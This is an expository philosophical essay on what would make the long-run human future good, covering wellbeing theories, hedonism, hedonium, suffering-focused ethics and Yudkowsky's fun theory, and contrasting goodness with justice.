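# What would make the long-run future good for humans, and how that question differs from justice

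## Two questions about the future, and the terms they need

Moral philosophers ask what would make the long-run future good for human beings. The question concerns life over centuries and far longer, in a world where poverty, disease and drudgery no longer determine how people live and they have to decide what to do with their time and wealth. Some philosophers answer that a good future is full of good experiences. Others say it depends on challenge and growth, or on achievement and meaning.

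Political philosophers have mostly studied what would make a society just, rather than what would make the future good. They ask what people owe one another and what a state may do, and the best-known modern answers come from John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Even in ordinary circumstances, a society can be good for people without being just, or the reverse, although most familiar injustices also make people miserable.

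In one imaginary seaside town, everybody pays a fair share of tax, the council allots houses and school places by rules that all the residents had a say in, and nobody can point to a neighbour who has cheated them. The town is also dull, and most of its people are mildly bored from adolescence on. A second town is a delightful place to live, with good music and long friendships. Its prosperity depends on a strip of harbour that a dozen fishing families sold two generations ago to a buyer who lied to them about its worth. Their grandchildren have never heard of the lie and are as cheerful as everyone else. Most people would say that life goes better in the second town, and also that the second town is the one with a debt to settle.

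A debt of this kind differs from a shortage of happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* starts from a definition in the Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law: "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". Justice concerns the claims of separate people, so the fishing families' claim stands even if paying them would make the town slightly less happy on balance. People can demand what they are due instead of begging for it as charity, and others may usually force a debtor to pay. An injustice also requires somebody who did the wrong or could have prevented it, so the boredom in the dull town, though a pity, would be unjust only if some person or institution were answerable for it.

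David Hume thought that if everyone already had whatever they could want, nobody would have thought of justice. That is plausible for bread and housing, but less so for votes and public offices, which no amount of wealth can make unlimited. A past fraud may also still need to be put right, even if everyone is now rich.

### Good in itself, and good for someone

Judging a future means separating final value, which something has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has because it leads to something else good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. It is good because their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the answer has to be "it just is". Whatever is good at that point has final value, and everything earlier in the chain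 has instrumental value. The value of money and medicine is mostly instrumental. This makes a world of abundance hard to assess, because much of what people now work for would already have served its purpose.

Many writers say "intrinsic" where this account says "final". *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) explains why some philosophers distinguish the two. In the usage that comes from G. E. Moore, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, while a thing has final value if it is valuable as an end. The first ascent of a mountain might be valuable as an end partly because it was the first, even if the tenth climber made exactly the same moves. If achievements are like this, their final value depends on history as well as on what happens inside the person who achieves them.

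Philosophers disagree about which things are final goods. William Frankena's list, one of the longest, includes pleasure, knowledge, love, beauty, freedom, experiences of achievement, adventure and novelty, and the just distribution of goods and evils. So justice can be one of the many things that make a future good. Someone who accepts Frankena's list would judge the lively town slightly less good because of its history. But if the grandchildren learned of the fraud, they would presumably ask for the harbour, not for the town to be judged less good.

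Wellbeing is a narrower notion, meaning how well a life goes for the one living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts it with the serenity of a Vermeer, which is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Something can also be good for someone without making the world better. Good health is good for a villain, but one may still doubt that the world is better for his having it. Welfarists think wellbeing is the only thing that ultimately matters, while people who value untouched wilderness, whether or not anyone benefits from it, disagree.

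### Three theories of wellbeing

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the view its simplest form, measured a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration. Hedonists think friendship and knowledge are good for people only because people enjoy them, and only to the extent that they do.

On the preference view, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants, in some suitable sense. The person must actually get it, so hallucinating that you have written a great novel does not satisfy a desire to write one. The qualification "in some suitable sense" is needed because of cases like one from Derek Parfit. He imagines a drug, free and always available, that gives no pleasure but leaves you with a strong craving for it every morning, which you then satisfy. If every satisfied desire improved a life,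 addiction to this drug would greatly improve yours. Defenders of the view therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, or to the desires a person would have if fully informed.

On the objective list view, things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement make a life better in themselves, not only because of how they feel. Critics often call this élitist because it implies that some things are good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some defenders soften the view by counting the goods on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants them. Others accept the charge but point out that the view implies nothing about what a government may do. For example, someone can believe that opera improves a life and still deny that a government may force people to attend it.

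Suppose a retired bus driver takes up the cello. A hedonist approves because the driver enjoys her evenings more, a defender of the preference view because she had always wanted to play, and an objective-list theorist because she has gained a skill and an ear for beauty. All three would support paying for her lessons. Now suppose a pill could give her the pleasure of playing well and remove her wish to play. The hedonist should welcome it if the pleasure is as great and lasts as long. The objective-list theorist sees a loss, and the defender of the preference view has to decide whether the wish she had before the pill still counts.

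In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues that theories of wellbeing agree today only because of present circumstances. Most help now takes the form of money, education or health care, which are useful whatever wellbeing turns out to be, and the objective goods that people say they want mostly make them feel better as well. He also suspects that philosophers keep the theories that fit shared intuitions about practical cases, and that similar evolutionary and competitive pressures shaped those intuitions in everyone. Many different theories can agree on those cases and still disagree about others. If he is right, a theory that handles the cello lessons well gives us very weak evidence about the pill.

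A civilisation that could design minds and their surroundings could make beings who live in bliss without knowledge or friends, or beings whose every preference is met but who feel next to nothing. It would face choices like these nearly all the time. MacAskill's example is a future full of "happiness machines", which are blissful but lack meaningful autonomy or growth. Such a future might lack almost everything of value on an objective list view. But if only conscious experience matters, a civilisation would waste resources by spending them on rich and strenuous lives when it could have run happiness machines.

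### Three futures to compare

Three imagined futures make these disagreements easier to follow. Assume that all of them last equally long.

The free and abundant society comes from an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought. They call it "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and can join any of a wide range of groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth is a natural paradise again. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. The description leaves open who owns what, who governs, and whether there is anything people still need to do.

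The bliss future is a version of the happiness machines. Its minds are in constant, intense pleasure. They have no autonomy, make no friends, never learn or become anything, and are not bothered by any of this. Nobody suffered to bring them about. Moore would have rejected this future because he thought it absurd to prefer a world of pleasure alone to one with very slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty.

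In the modest just society, a hundred million people live on one planet, safe from war and disaster. The courts are honest, no one is at another's mercy, and everyone can accept the rules that decide who gets what and who holds office. People live ordinary lives and don't build great monuments or settle other star systems. They work, some at jobs they find tedious, and they marry happily or unhappily, fall ill and die at about ninety.

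### Putting a number on a future

To say that one of these futures is "twice as good" as another, one needs a scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse build theirs out of gambles, borrowing a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised for individual preferences. Extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor, gets the value 0. The best feasible future gets the value 1. "Best feasible" does not mean perfect; it means a future at the 99.99th percentile, about as good as things would get if they went exceptionally well. For any future *F* in between, find the chance *p* at which having *F* for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Then

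*v*(*F*) = *p*.

The gamble has an expected value of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, and *F* is by assumption as good as the gamble.

Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome*, a summary of the essay, gives an example. It compares a guarantee of the free and abundant society with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. The guarantee intuitively seems much better, which implies that the society's value is well above 0.1. Someone who finds the two options equally good once the chance of the best future reaches 60% values the society at 0.6. For that person, it is a "mostly-great future", the term for anything at 0.5 or more, but not a "eutopia", which requires at least 0.9. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the intuition favoring the guarantee is mistaken and the true value is probably far lower, because they believe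 that great futures are a narrow target.

Someone can rate a gamble above a sure thing, meaning that it is the better prospect to hope for, and still think it very wrong to take that risk with other people's lives. A future can also score low without being bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that talk of tiny fractions can make a future sound barren when it might be far better than the present, with real joy and discovery.

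Some moral views do not fit on the scale. The scale requires that any two prospects be comparable, but a person may reasonably think that the bliss future and the modest just society are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. It also requires that there always be some chance *p* at which the gamble is exactly as good as the future it is compared with. Someone might think the bliss future better than extinction but give it up for any chance, however small, of a world with love in it, and then no value of *p* would represent her view. Other people reject impartial goodness and think there is only what is good for particular people. MacAskill regards such views as reasonable and mostly sets them aside. He also leaves out whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process, so we cannot conclude from a high value of *v* alone that nobody has a debt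 to settle.

### How many people, and how far ahead

Population size also matters, because the three futures differ enormously in how many people they contain. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing, so a thousandfold difference in numbers can outweigh almost any difference in how well each life goes. On critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and subtracts value if its wellbeing falls below it. A bliss future whose minds each ran for an hour might then be worse than nothing, however happy the hour, though it could still be extremely good on the total view. On person-affecting views, in their simplest form, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody who exists in both. Adding happy people is then no improvement in itself, because they would not have missed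 out by never existing.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is among the key moral priorities of our time (the weak version) or the key one (the strong version). Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, trace the standard case to three premises: that people in the far future matter morally, that there may be vast numbers of them, and that present actions can predictably affect how their world goes. They cite a fairly conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, or some 10,000 for every person now alive. The argument rests on beneficence, a duty to do good impartially. It requires only that this duty be weighty, not that one must always do the most good. When the paper was written, political philosophers, who reason more from values such as justice and legitimacy, had hardly discussed longtermism, and their work on future generations mostly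 stopped at the near or medium term.

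## The view that good experiences make a future good

On the experiential view, a future is good only through the conscious experiences it contains. Art, science, friendship and fair laws may matter enormously, but only because they affect how life feels to somebody. Defenders of hedonism, the version that counts only pleasantness, use "pleasure" to mean any experience that feels good, including finishing a proof. Hedonism has a poor reputation partly because people associate "pleasure" with things like food and warm baths.

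### Why only experience might count

The fullest case for this view is still Henry Sidgwick's, from the Victorian era. In *Methods of Ethics*, he asks what in a human life could be good as an end. He rules out its physical side, because a body considered merely as particles in motion is neither good nor bad. He also rules out survival, because if all life were as undesirable as its worst stretches, anything that tended to preserve it would be thoroughly bad. He concludes that whatever is ultimately desirable must be found in consciousness. It follows that humanity's survival is worth having only if the lives that come after are worth having.

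Sidgwick thought the same about beauty. He remarks, in a passage G. E. Moore quotes in the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate. Moore disagreed, and thought a beautiful world better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. Neither side can offer the other much argument beyond the example itself.

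The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, a modern defender of hedonism, gives a different example in a workshop draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2003). A woman writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and runs her own life, but enjoys none of it, perhaps carrying on out of duty. Crisp doubts that her life is of any value for her, and it is hard not to share his doubt. A critic might reply that achievement is good for people only when they enjoy it, and that the two together are worth more than the enjoyment alone. Crisp answers that if achievement adds something alongside enjoyment, it should also add something without it. That seems too quick, since salt improves a stew but is no good on its own.

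The case also depends on how people know that an experience is good. According to Sidgwick, only the person having a feeling can tell directly how desirable it is, at the time she has it, and her judgment is final. She can hardly be wrong about whether her tooth hurts, though she may be wrong about whether her theory is true or her husband is faithful. The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, goes further and treats the goodness of pleasure as a moral fact that people can observe. Even if she is right, experiencing pleasure doesn't show anyone that nothing else is good.

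So the hedonist still has to explain why the rivals to good feelings have no value of their own. Sidgwick admits that people want things other than good feelings. A man may prefer knowing the truth to believing a comfortable fiction, even though the truth hurts more. If he later discovers that his "truth" was false, he will think he chose badly, whereas no discovery could make him think that about a choice between two feelings. He wanted a relation between his mind and the facts. Sidgwick claims that, when we think about it calmly, such a relation has no value apart from the happiness it brings to someone.

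To support this, Sidgwick points out that common sense praises knowledge, beauty and freedom roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. Hardly anyone would still admire a form of government if they were certain it made nobody happier. People honour science most when it has practical benefits, and in the Victorian quarrel over vivisection both sides argued mainly about benefits and suffering. Sidgwick can also explain why people value such things for their own sake. People who aim only at happiness tend to miss it, so they tend to be happier if they care about truth or music directly. Crisp speculates that our respect for achievement may have begun among hunter-gatherers, because those who achieved more probably won food and esteem from their fellows.

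An objective-list theorist would expect much the same pattern, however. If knowledge is both good in itself and usually pleasant, praise for it will track pleasure fairly closely, whichever of the two justifies the praise. The story about origins also casts doubt on the value of pleasure, since evolution gave us our taste for pleasure too. Crisp replies that all human beings have always sought pleasure, while how much people prize individual achievement varies from culture to culture. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a perfectly simulated life, is the best-known challenge to the whole explanation.

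Sidgwick's last argument is that anyone who thinks several things are good in themselves has to say how much truth is worth how much beauty, and how much pain either would justify. He could find no systematic way to do this except to measure everything by happiness. The argument may appeal most to people who plan on a large scale, since a civilisation allocating a galaxy's worth of energy would need some way to compare these goods. But the convenience of a single measure is not evidence that happiness is the only thing good in itself.

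Crisp defends hedonism only as a theory of wellbeing, and leaves room for aesthetic or moral values that benefit nobody. To judge whole futures by his conclusion, one also has to be a welfarist.

### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp also devised a well-known problem for his own side. In it, you are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, have many friends and die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as you like. If only pleasure counts, and longer pleasures count for more, it seems that a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's.

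John Stuart Mill answered this kind of objection by arguing that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, as people who know both kinds can tell. Critics replied that either the higher pleasures are simply more pleasant or something besides pleasure makes them better, in which case Mill has given up hedonism. Crisp thinks a hedonist can answer them. Someone who has just finished *Pride and Prejudice* may say that no amount of cold lemonade could give her what she enjoyed in the novel's wit and syntax. She is comparing enjoyments, and one is so much greater that no quantity of the other makes up for it.

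The angel could also improve the offer by altering your desires so that you would want the oyster's experiences far more strongly than you have ever wanted anything. In the 2003 draft, Crisp defined an enjoyable experience as one that the person wants, while having it, because of how it feels. Stronger wanting then means more enjoyment, and he accepts that the altered oyster life could be better for you. In the published version, Crisp (2006) instead defends the older idea that enjoyment has a feeling tone of its own. The usual objection is that a good meal, a brisk walk and a string quartet have no sensation in common. One response, which Moen develops in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, is that pleasantness is more like the volume of a sound than a particular sound, since very different experiences can all be high or low on one scale that runs from pain to pleasure.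 On this account, the angel would have to make the oyster's experiences feel better to improve its life, and strengthening the desire for them would not be enough.

Some people who accept that only experience matters still think that more than pleasantness makes an experience good. They hold that the felt depth of understanding something, or of being moved by it, makes an experience better than an equally pleasant one without it. This gives a more natural reason for choosing Haydn. But Sidgwick thought that what remains in the mind when an insight's pleasantness and truth are set aside is neither good nor bad. If the truth of the insight is what counts, the value no longer lies in the experience. Defenders of the richer view therefore have to insist that a brilliant false insight is exactly as good as a true one that feels the same.

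### Raising the baseline

Sidgwick's ideal was happiness for "the innumerable multitude of sentient beings, present and to come". On this view, human beings and the things they have built matter only as sources of experience. Planners who accept it can work on both how many experiences there are and how good they are.

The British philosopher David Pearce (1995), in *The hedonistic imperative*, wants to make experiences better by changing biology. He would first increase the number of dopamine neurons in the brain's reward circuit and weaken the feedback that inhibits them. He would then target serotonin, which he associates with calm, and finally use gene therapy to remove the genetic basis of suffering, eventually throughout the living world. He considers social reform insufficient, and draws on the experience of the young Mill, who asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform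 he worked for came about and had to admit that he would not. According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, Pearce thinks Mill was right because people's moods return to a set-point, so with our present genes we would suffer even in a Garden of Eden.

Pearce's aim, as quoted in EA Forum's *David Pearce*, is "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss" rather than uniform, permanent ecstasy. People learn from pain and disappointment that something is wrong, and he wants to keep that signal while raising the whole range of experience. Someone who burnt her hand or quarrelled with a friend would then go from feeling superb to feeling very good, and she would still have a reason to move her hand or apologise. People could go on caring about most of what they care about now.

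His followers' favourite evidence is the case of Jo Cameron, who feels virtually no pain and is never anxious. After a hip replacement she rated her pain at 0 or 1 out of 10. MLO's *Study reveals unique molecular machinery of woman who can't feel pain* reports that researchers at University College London traced her condition to a mutation in a gene called FAAH-OUT. The mutation reduces the activity of another gene, FAAH. She has had some mild accidents with her stove but, as Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* notes, she cries at sad films and seems entirely normal. Joshua Michael Sparks founded the Far Out Initiative in 2023, in conversation with Pearce, to pursue the finding, according to Manifund's fundraising page *An Update* (2026).

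Cameron's case counts against the old idea that nobody could learn or sympathise without suffering. But she is only one person, in a safe country with good surgeons, and nobody knows how a whole population like her would fare. Copying her chemistry has also proved difficult. The encyclopedia article *Jo Cameron* describes trials of FAAH-blocking drugs for pain, anxiety and depression as unsuccessful or disappointing so far. Pearce (2026) concedes that in 2007 he was perhaps too confident about how quickly civilisation would change, but he thinks the scientific case has become much stronger since.

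### Extrapolating from the best moments

Removing misery would not settle how good life could become. *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) is written as a letter to present-day people from a possible future self. The writer asks for longer and safer lives, greater mental powers, and higher wellbeing. He says that suffering must end, but that there is also an "upside imperative" to develop enjoyments no one has yet had. He locates Utopia in awareness, which sounds like the experiential view, and he praises pleasure extravagantly. But he has also read every library and lived many kinds of life, and he treats understanding as part of what makes the pleasure worth having. He warns that emotions have functions and that fools will build fools' paradises if they start this work too early.

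Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Actually possible*, argues that most people picture a good future on much too small a scale. Their "concrete utopias", as he calls them, resemble the present with its problems fixed and its best parts extended. He borrows Bostrom's comparison to apes deciding whether to become human, who might have listed unlimited bananas as an advantage. "Sublime utopias" avoid this mistake by stressing how far the future would exceed our understanding, but they can end up with no content at all, which is why perfect union with God is harder to look forward to than seeing your family again.

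Carlsmith takes a position between them. He starts from the best moments people have had, such as falling in love or suddenly seeing the world as vast and beautiful, and supposes that life could go much further in the same direction. He has good reason to think life can be at least as good as those moments, because they have happened. To argue that it could be better still, he points to the brain, which runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at hundreds of metres per second at most. Small changes in its chemistry make large differences to how life feels, so it would be odd if human brains had already reached the limit of how good experience can be.

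That makes it likely that better experiences are possible, but it doesn't show how much better they could be. Carlsmith admits that his extrapolation might fail because we may not care, or be able to care, about things so different in depth and intensity from what we have now. His examples also don't help settle the dispute with the objective-list theorist, because people often describe such moments as finally seeing something real, and would feel cheated to learn that they had seen nothing. In practice, he wants people only to protect the chance that wiser people could build Utopia later, not to design it now.

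### Hedonium

If only pleasantness counts, there may be ways to produce it with much less energy than human lives use. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman notes that the Sun puts out many times more energy than all life on Earth uses, and only a fraction of what life uses powers nervous systems. Advanced computers might run copies of those nervous systems on far less energy. If conscious software is possible, people could then strip it down to whatever produces the most pleasure. Shulman called matter arranged to give the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and its painful counterpart "dolorium".

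Let *E*₊ be the energy a civilisation spends on hedonium and *E*₋ the energy it spends on dolorium, with *H* and *D* the pleasure and pain that each yields per unit. For a hedonist who adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, the value of settling the galaxy is then roughly

*E*₊*H* − *E*₋*D*.

Everything else, including all human life on Earth, would be too small to matter to the total. Shulman expects *H* and *D* to be equal, so only the quantities of hedonium and dolorium would matter. Even a weakly benevolent civilisation should then produce much more pleasure than pain, because few people want to make dolorium. One reader objected that the quantities might rise together, because a faction that cared only about pleasure would be easy to blackmail with threats to create pain. Competition for resources would also tend to eliminate anyone who devoted many resources to either. Shulman replied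 by asking whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

Many readers think hedonium is reason enough to reject hedonism. A hedonist can reply that hedonium repels us because we imagine it from outside, as grey machinery, while by stipulation it feels better from inside than anything we know. But this reply assumes that a mind with almost everything removed could still feel intense joy. Cameron's case doesn't support that assumption, because she has a whole human mind and lacks only some of its pains.

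### How far apart experiences lie

Carlsmith and Shulman both assume that some experiences can be enormously better than others. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, looked for evidence of this in people's memories. They hypothesize that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. An ordinary happiness scale from 0 to 10 can hardly represent such a range.

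Respondents to a 2019 online pilot survey were paid $1.75 each. After 13 likely bots or joke answers were removed, 97 people aged 21 to 64 remained. They named their two most pleasurable and two most painful experiences, described the top ones, and rated each on a slider from 0 to 10. They then estimated how many times worse the most painful experience was than the second most painful, and answered a matching question about pleasure. For both pain and pleasure, the median answer was 2, but some answers were much higher and the average was about 5.

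If every step down from the top halved the intensity, a few steps would cover the whole hypothesised range. The paper's estimate is about six, though six doublings give only 64 and it takes seven to pass 100. The survey doesn't show that intensity keeps halving at each step. If a few experiences are exceptional, the gap between the top two may well be larger than the gaps below it.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people whose experiences followed either a bell curve or a distribution with more extreme values. The more extreme distribution matched the survey better. But they first rescaled every set of answers to run from 0 to 1, so the match concerns only the shape of the distribution, not how wide the range of experience is.

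The answers were noisy. Some people said their worst pain was "zero times" worse than the second-worst, or half as bad, and others gave the second-worst pain a higher score than the worst. Removing such answers cut the usable responses about pain from 91 to 65. Of the people who remained, 86 per cent described a larger gap in words than their slider scores implied. For example, someone might score two pains at 10 and 8, a ratio of 1.25, but call the first twice as bad. The researchers suspect that people run out of room near the top of the scale. People may also say "twice as bad" when they just mean "much worse".

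These ratios are decent evidence that people's most extreme experiences are much more intense than the rest, and that a 0-to-10 scale can hide the difference. But they don't provide a unit of pleasure. Memory changes over the years, and people may remember a wedding as more intense than it was because it has become more important to them. One person's "twice" may not match another's, and a survey of people who have lived human lives cannot show what a redesigned mind might feel. The researchers themselves treat the answers as rough numerical intuitions, and such answers from 97 people are not enough to support a calculation of the best use of a galaxy.

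### If suffering counts for more

Some people who agree that only experience matters think preventing misery is more important than adding bliss. Pearce, for example, is a negative utilitarian, which means he gives priority to reducing suffering. Ludwig Raal, who interviewed him in 2025, contrasts this view with his own classical utilitarianism, which weighs pleasure and pain equally.

One reason to give priority to reducing suffering is that the worst pains seem much worse than the best pleasures are good. Few people would accept an hour of torture in exchange for an hour of anything. Shulman replies that evolution made us this way. An animal that dies loses all its future offspring, while one that mates gains a few at most, so injury had to hurt more than sex pleased. Designed minds need not inherit this difference. Simon Knutsson points out that even if such minds could produce pleasure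 as efficiently as pain, the hardware for pain might still be easier to build or take fewer resources.

Others doubt that there is anything to balance against suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions an old Epicurean idea that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain has gone. If that is right, no experience is better than perfect contentment, and it makes little sense to ask whether the greatest pleasure equals the greatest pain. The idea fits hunger and thirst better than it fits music, since someone who is already content may hear a song she loves and feel even better.

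Someone can also think pleasure and pain are equally intense and still care more about pain, as one of Shulman's readers did. Shulman suspected that this reader was discounting extreme pleasures because he had never felt anything like them, and would be less inclined to if he had felt both extremes. That may be right, but nobody has felt both, and a person who had just experienced the worst possible pain might equally refuse ever to risk it again. The reply also doesn't address people who worry that one person's bliss does nothing for another person's agony.

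On the strictest version of the view that suffering has priority, only suffering matters. This version doesn't fit Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, because it implies that no future could be better than a painless end to all sentient life. Most people who give priority to suffering hold a weaker view. They would accept a little pain for enough joy, but they would need much more joy than Sidgwick would to make up for the same pain.

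### What the view implies for the three futures

If the bliss future contains as many minds as the free and abundant society, a hedonist should rank it first, because its minds feel intense pleasure all the time, while people in the free and abundant society feel it only often. The minds in the bliss future know nothing and love no one, but a hedonist doesn't count this as a loss because they don't feel it as one. The free and abundant society comes second, and the modest just society comes a distant third because it has a thousandth of the people and their lives are more ordinary. For a hedonist, its honest courts matter only because of the security and goodwill they make people feel, and a fraud that nobody ever discovered or suffered from, like the one over the harbour, would not make the society worse.

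On the richer version of this view, the free and abundant society may be better, because its people feel curiosity, understanding and love, whereas people in the bliss future have only one good feeling, at full strength. Defenders of the richer version have not said how much more pleasure would make up for that difference.

Someone who counts only suffering would put the bliss future first, since nobody in it suffers. The free and abundant society has a thousand times as many people as the modest just one, so it would contain more total suffering unless each of its members suffered less than a thousandth as much. An empty universe would be as good as the bliss future and better than the other two.

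## Fun theory, or why a good future needs challenge, novelty and growth

Few readers have wanted to live in the perfect worlds that writers describe. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, George Orwell complained that Christian authors either called heaven indescribable or offered "gold, precious stones, and the endless singing of hymns", and that none of them could describe a condition in which an ordinary person would actively want to be. Orwell was a socialist, but he also criticized other utopias in the same essay, *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*. They seemed to him to be mainly about avoiding fuss, and he found no spontaneous gaiety in their inhabitants.

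Critics of progress have made use of this failure, citing the prospect of endless boredom to argue against longer lives and sometimes, according to LessWrong, against the whole Enlightenment ideal of a better future. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would eventually become tedious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, answered such critics in blog posts in December 2008 and January 2009. He called the subject fun theory, and asked what would keep life worth living for a very long time once people had everything they needed. Much of what he counts as fun is hard work, and some of it isn't especially pleasant.

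### An ordinary day in Utopia

Yudkowsky condensed the series into advice for novelists and futurists, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009). In the first Law, he tells them to picture a typical day for someone who has been adapting to Utopia for a while. A poor and exhausted peasant is delighted to hear that in heaven he will never have to work again and the streets are gold. Two months later, he has stopped noticing the streets. He was promised an end to his poverty and exhaustion, but nothing to do with his days.

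People in a good future will need challenge. Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of a life. He would remove drudgery to make room for difficult things worth doing, but would not abolish work altogether. John Rawls similarly assumed that people enjoy using their abilities more as those abilities grow. The difficulty has to suit the person, and in *Complex Novelty* (2008) Yudkowsky looks for fun in problems that are neither trivial nor impossible. The range of such problems shifts as people learn, because some become too easy to be interesting while others that used to be hopeless become merely very hard.

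The same post begins with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* that Yudkowsky finds horrifying. Peer, a man who lives as software, has 162,329 table legs in a warehouse and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He has already contributed to group theory, written more than three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. A program he runs gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and each absorbs him completely while it lasts.

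Yudkowsky's main complaint is that Peer learns nothing from the 162,329th leg that he hadn't learnt from the ones before it. The novelty Yudkowsky cares about is having something to learn. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers, among other things, that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. A second scrambled cube is still fun, though less so. A larger cube adds little, and repainting the cube in different colours would add nothing.

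### How much fun there is

Learning therefore uses up fun. A more intelligent mind sees sooner that two problems are the same, so it might run out of new ones faster, and Peer might be best off becoming so unintelligent that every table leg seems new. Yudkowsky replies that a chimpanzee can't understand the cube at all. A more intelligent mind loses some old problems but gains new ones, and he thinks the gains are much larger.

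He suggests how the total might grow, without putting a number on it. If *N* stands for the size of a mind, the number of problems it can represent grows roughly as 2ᴺ. Only a small share of these would be fun, but even if the amount of fun grew only as *N*², he thinks there would be so much that nobody could bear to stay at one level of intelligence long enough to finish it. In an earlier essay, *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he had guessed from the difference between apes and humans that fun grows exponentially with intelligence, though he admitted he couldn't prove it mathematically.

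Whether the supply lasts also depends on how quickly a mind uses it. Write *F*(*N*) for the stock of fun open to a mind of size *N*, and *r*(*N*) for the rate at which that mind exhausts it. The stock then lasts for

*T*(*N*) = *F*(*N*) / *r*(*N*).

If *F* grows as *N*² and *r* grows as *N*, doubling a mind's size makes its supply last twice as long, but if *r* grows as *N*³, the supply lasts half as long. Yudkowsky gives reasons to think *F* is large but says little about *r*, so his optimism depends partly on a guess about *r*.

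He also looks for a sign that deep insights never run out. The Busy Beaver problem asks for the most steps a simple computing machine with *N* internal states can take before it halts. For one to four states the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. When he wrote, nobody had proved the answer for five, though it was likely 47,176,870. No single program can find the answer for every *N*, which suggests to him that larger machines keep doing things that nobody could have deduced from smaller ones. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and concedes that people might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger machines.

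One of Yudkowsky's readers raised a more practical worry. If people could copy insights directly into each other's heads, a discovery would have to be new to everybody before it felt like a real one. There might not be enough natural problems to go round, and the reader couldn't see why solving yet another invented puzzle was any better than turning another table leg. Yudkowsky's argument about the size of the space shows that there are enough puzzles, but not that they are worth solving. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, later widened his question from human minds to all minds, and asked which non-boring activities each kind could reach.

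People would have to grow to reach the new problems. Yudkowsky gives no figure for the speed, but he says a mind has to become more intelligent fast enough to integrate its old experiences and slowly enough to integrate its new intelligence. He also wants each person's life to get better over time, because people soon get used to whatever they have. According to LessWrong's summary of *Continuous Improvement* (2009), he was reluctant simply to remove this tendency and asked whether life could improve fast enough to stay ahead of it.

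Steady growth of this kind soon produces absurdly large numbers. Yudkowsky calculated, partly as a joke, that pleasure starting at one unit and rising by 10 per cent a year would pass 10³⁰⁸ units in less than 7,500 years. That is about the largest value a standard 64-bit floating-point number can hold. He didn't claim to know what a mind would have to do to feel that much pleasure. If feelings can only get so intense, lives that keep improving must improve in some other respect, such as understanding or skill.

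### Why he would keep boredom

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) puts boredom among the three most important human qualities, along with sympathy and consciousness. A hedonist might well treat it instead like toothache, as an unpleasant warning that better technology could make unnecessary.

He wants people to be bored by only some kinds of repetition. They shouldn't tire of breathing, which is too simple to vary and supports everything else, or of very general activities such as thinking, which leave room for endless variety. He imagines a chess computer with feelings that enjoys every game as a new contest until it gains the ability to watch its own program run and sees the same few steps repeating. Being bored by those steps would be as misplaced as getting sick of changing one's beliefs when the evidence changes. People should seek novelty between these extremes, in the particular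 games they play and things they find out.

Evolution probably gave us boredom because animals that explore find more food and mates. Yudkowsky thinks we now value exploring for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex even when they use birth control. An efficient planner without this value would explore only as long as that served its other goals, and then stick forever with the best method it had found. A species like this might discover the most exciting level of the most exciting video game and play nothing else for the rest of its existence.

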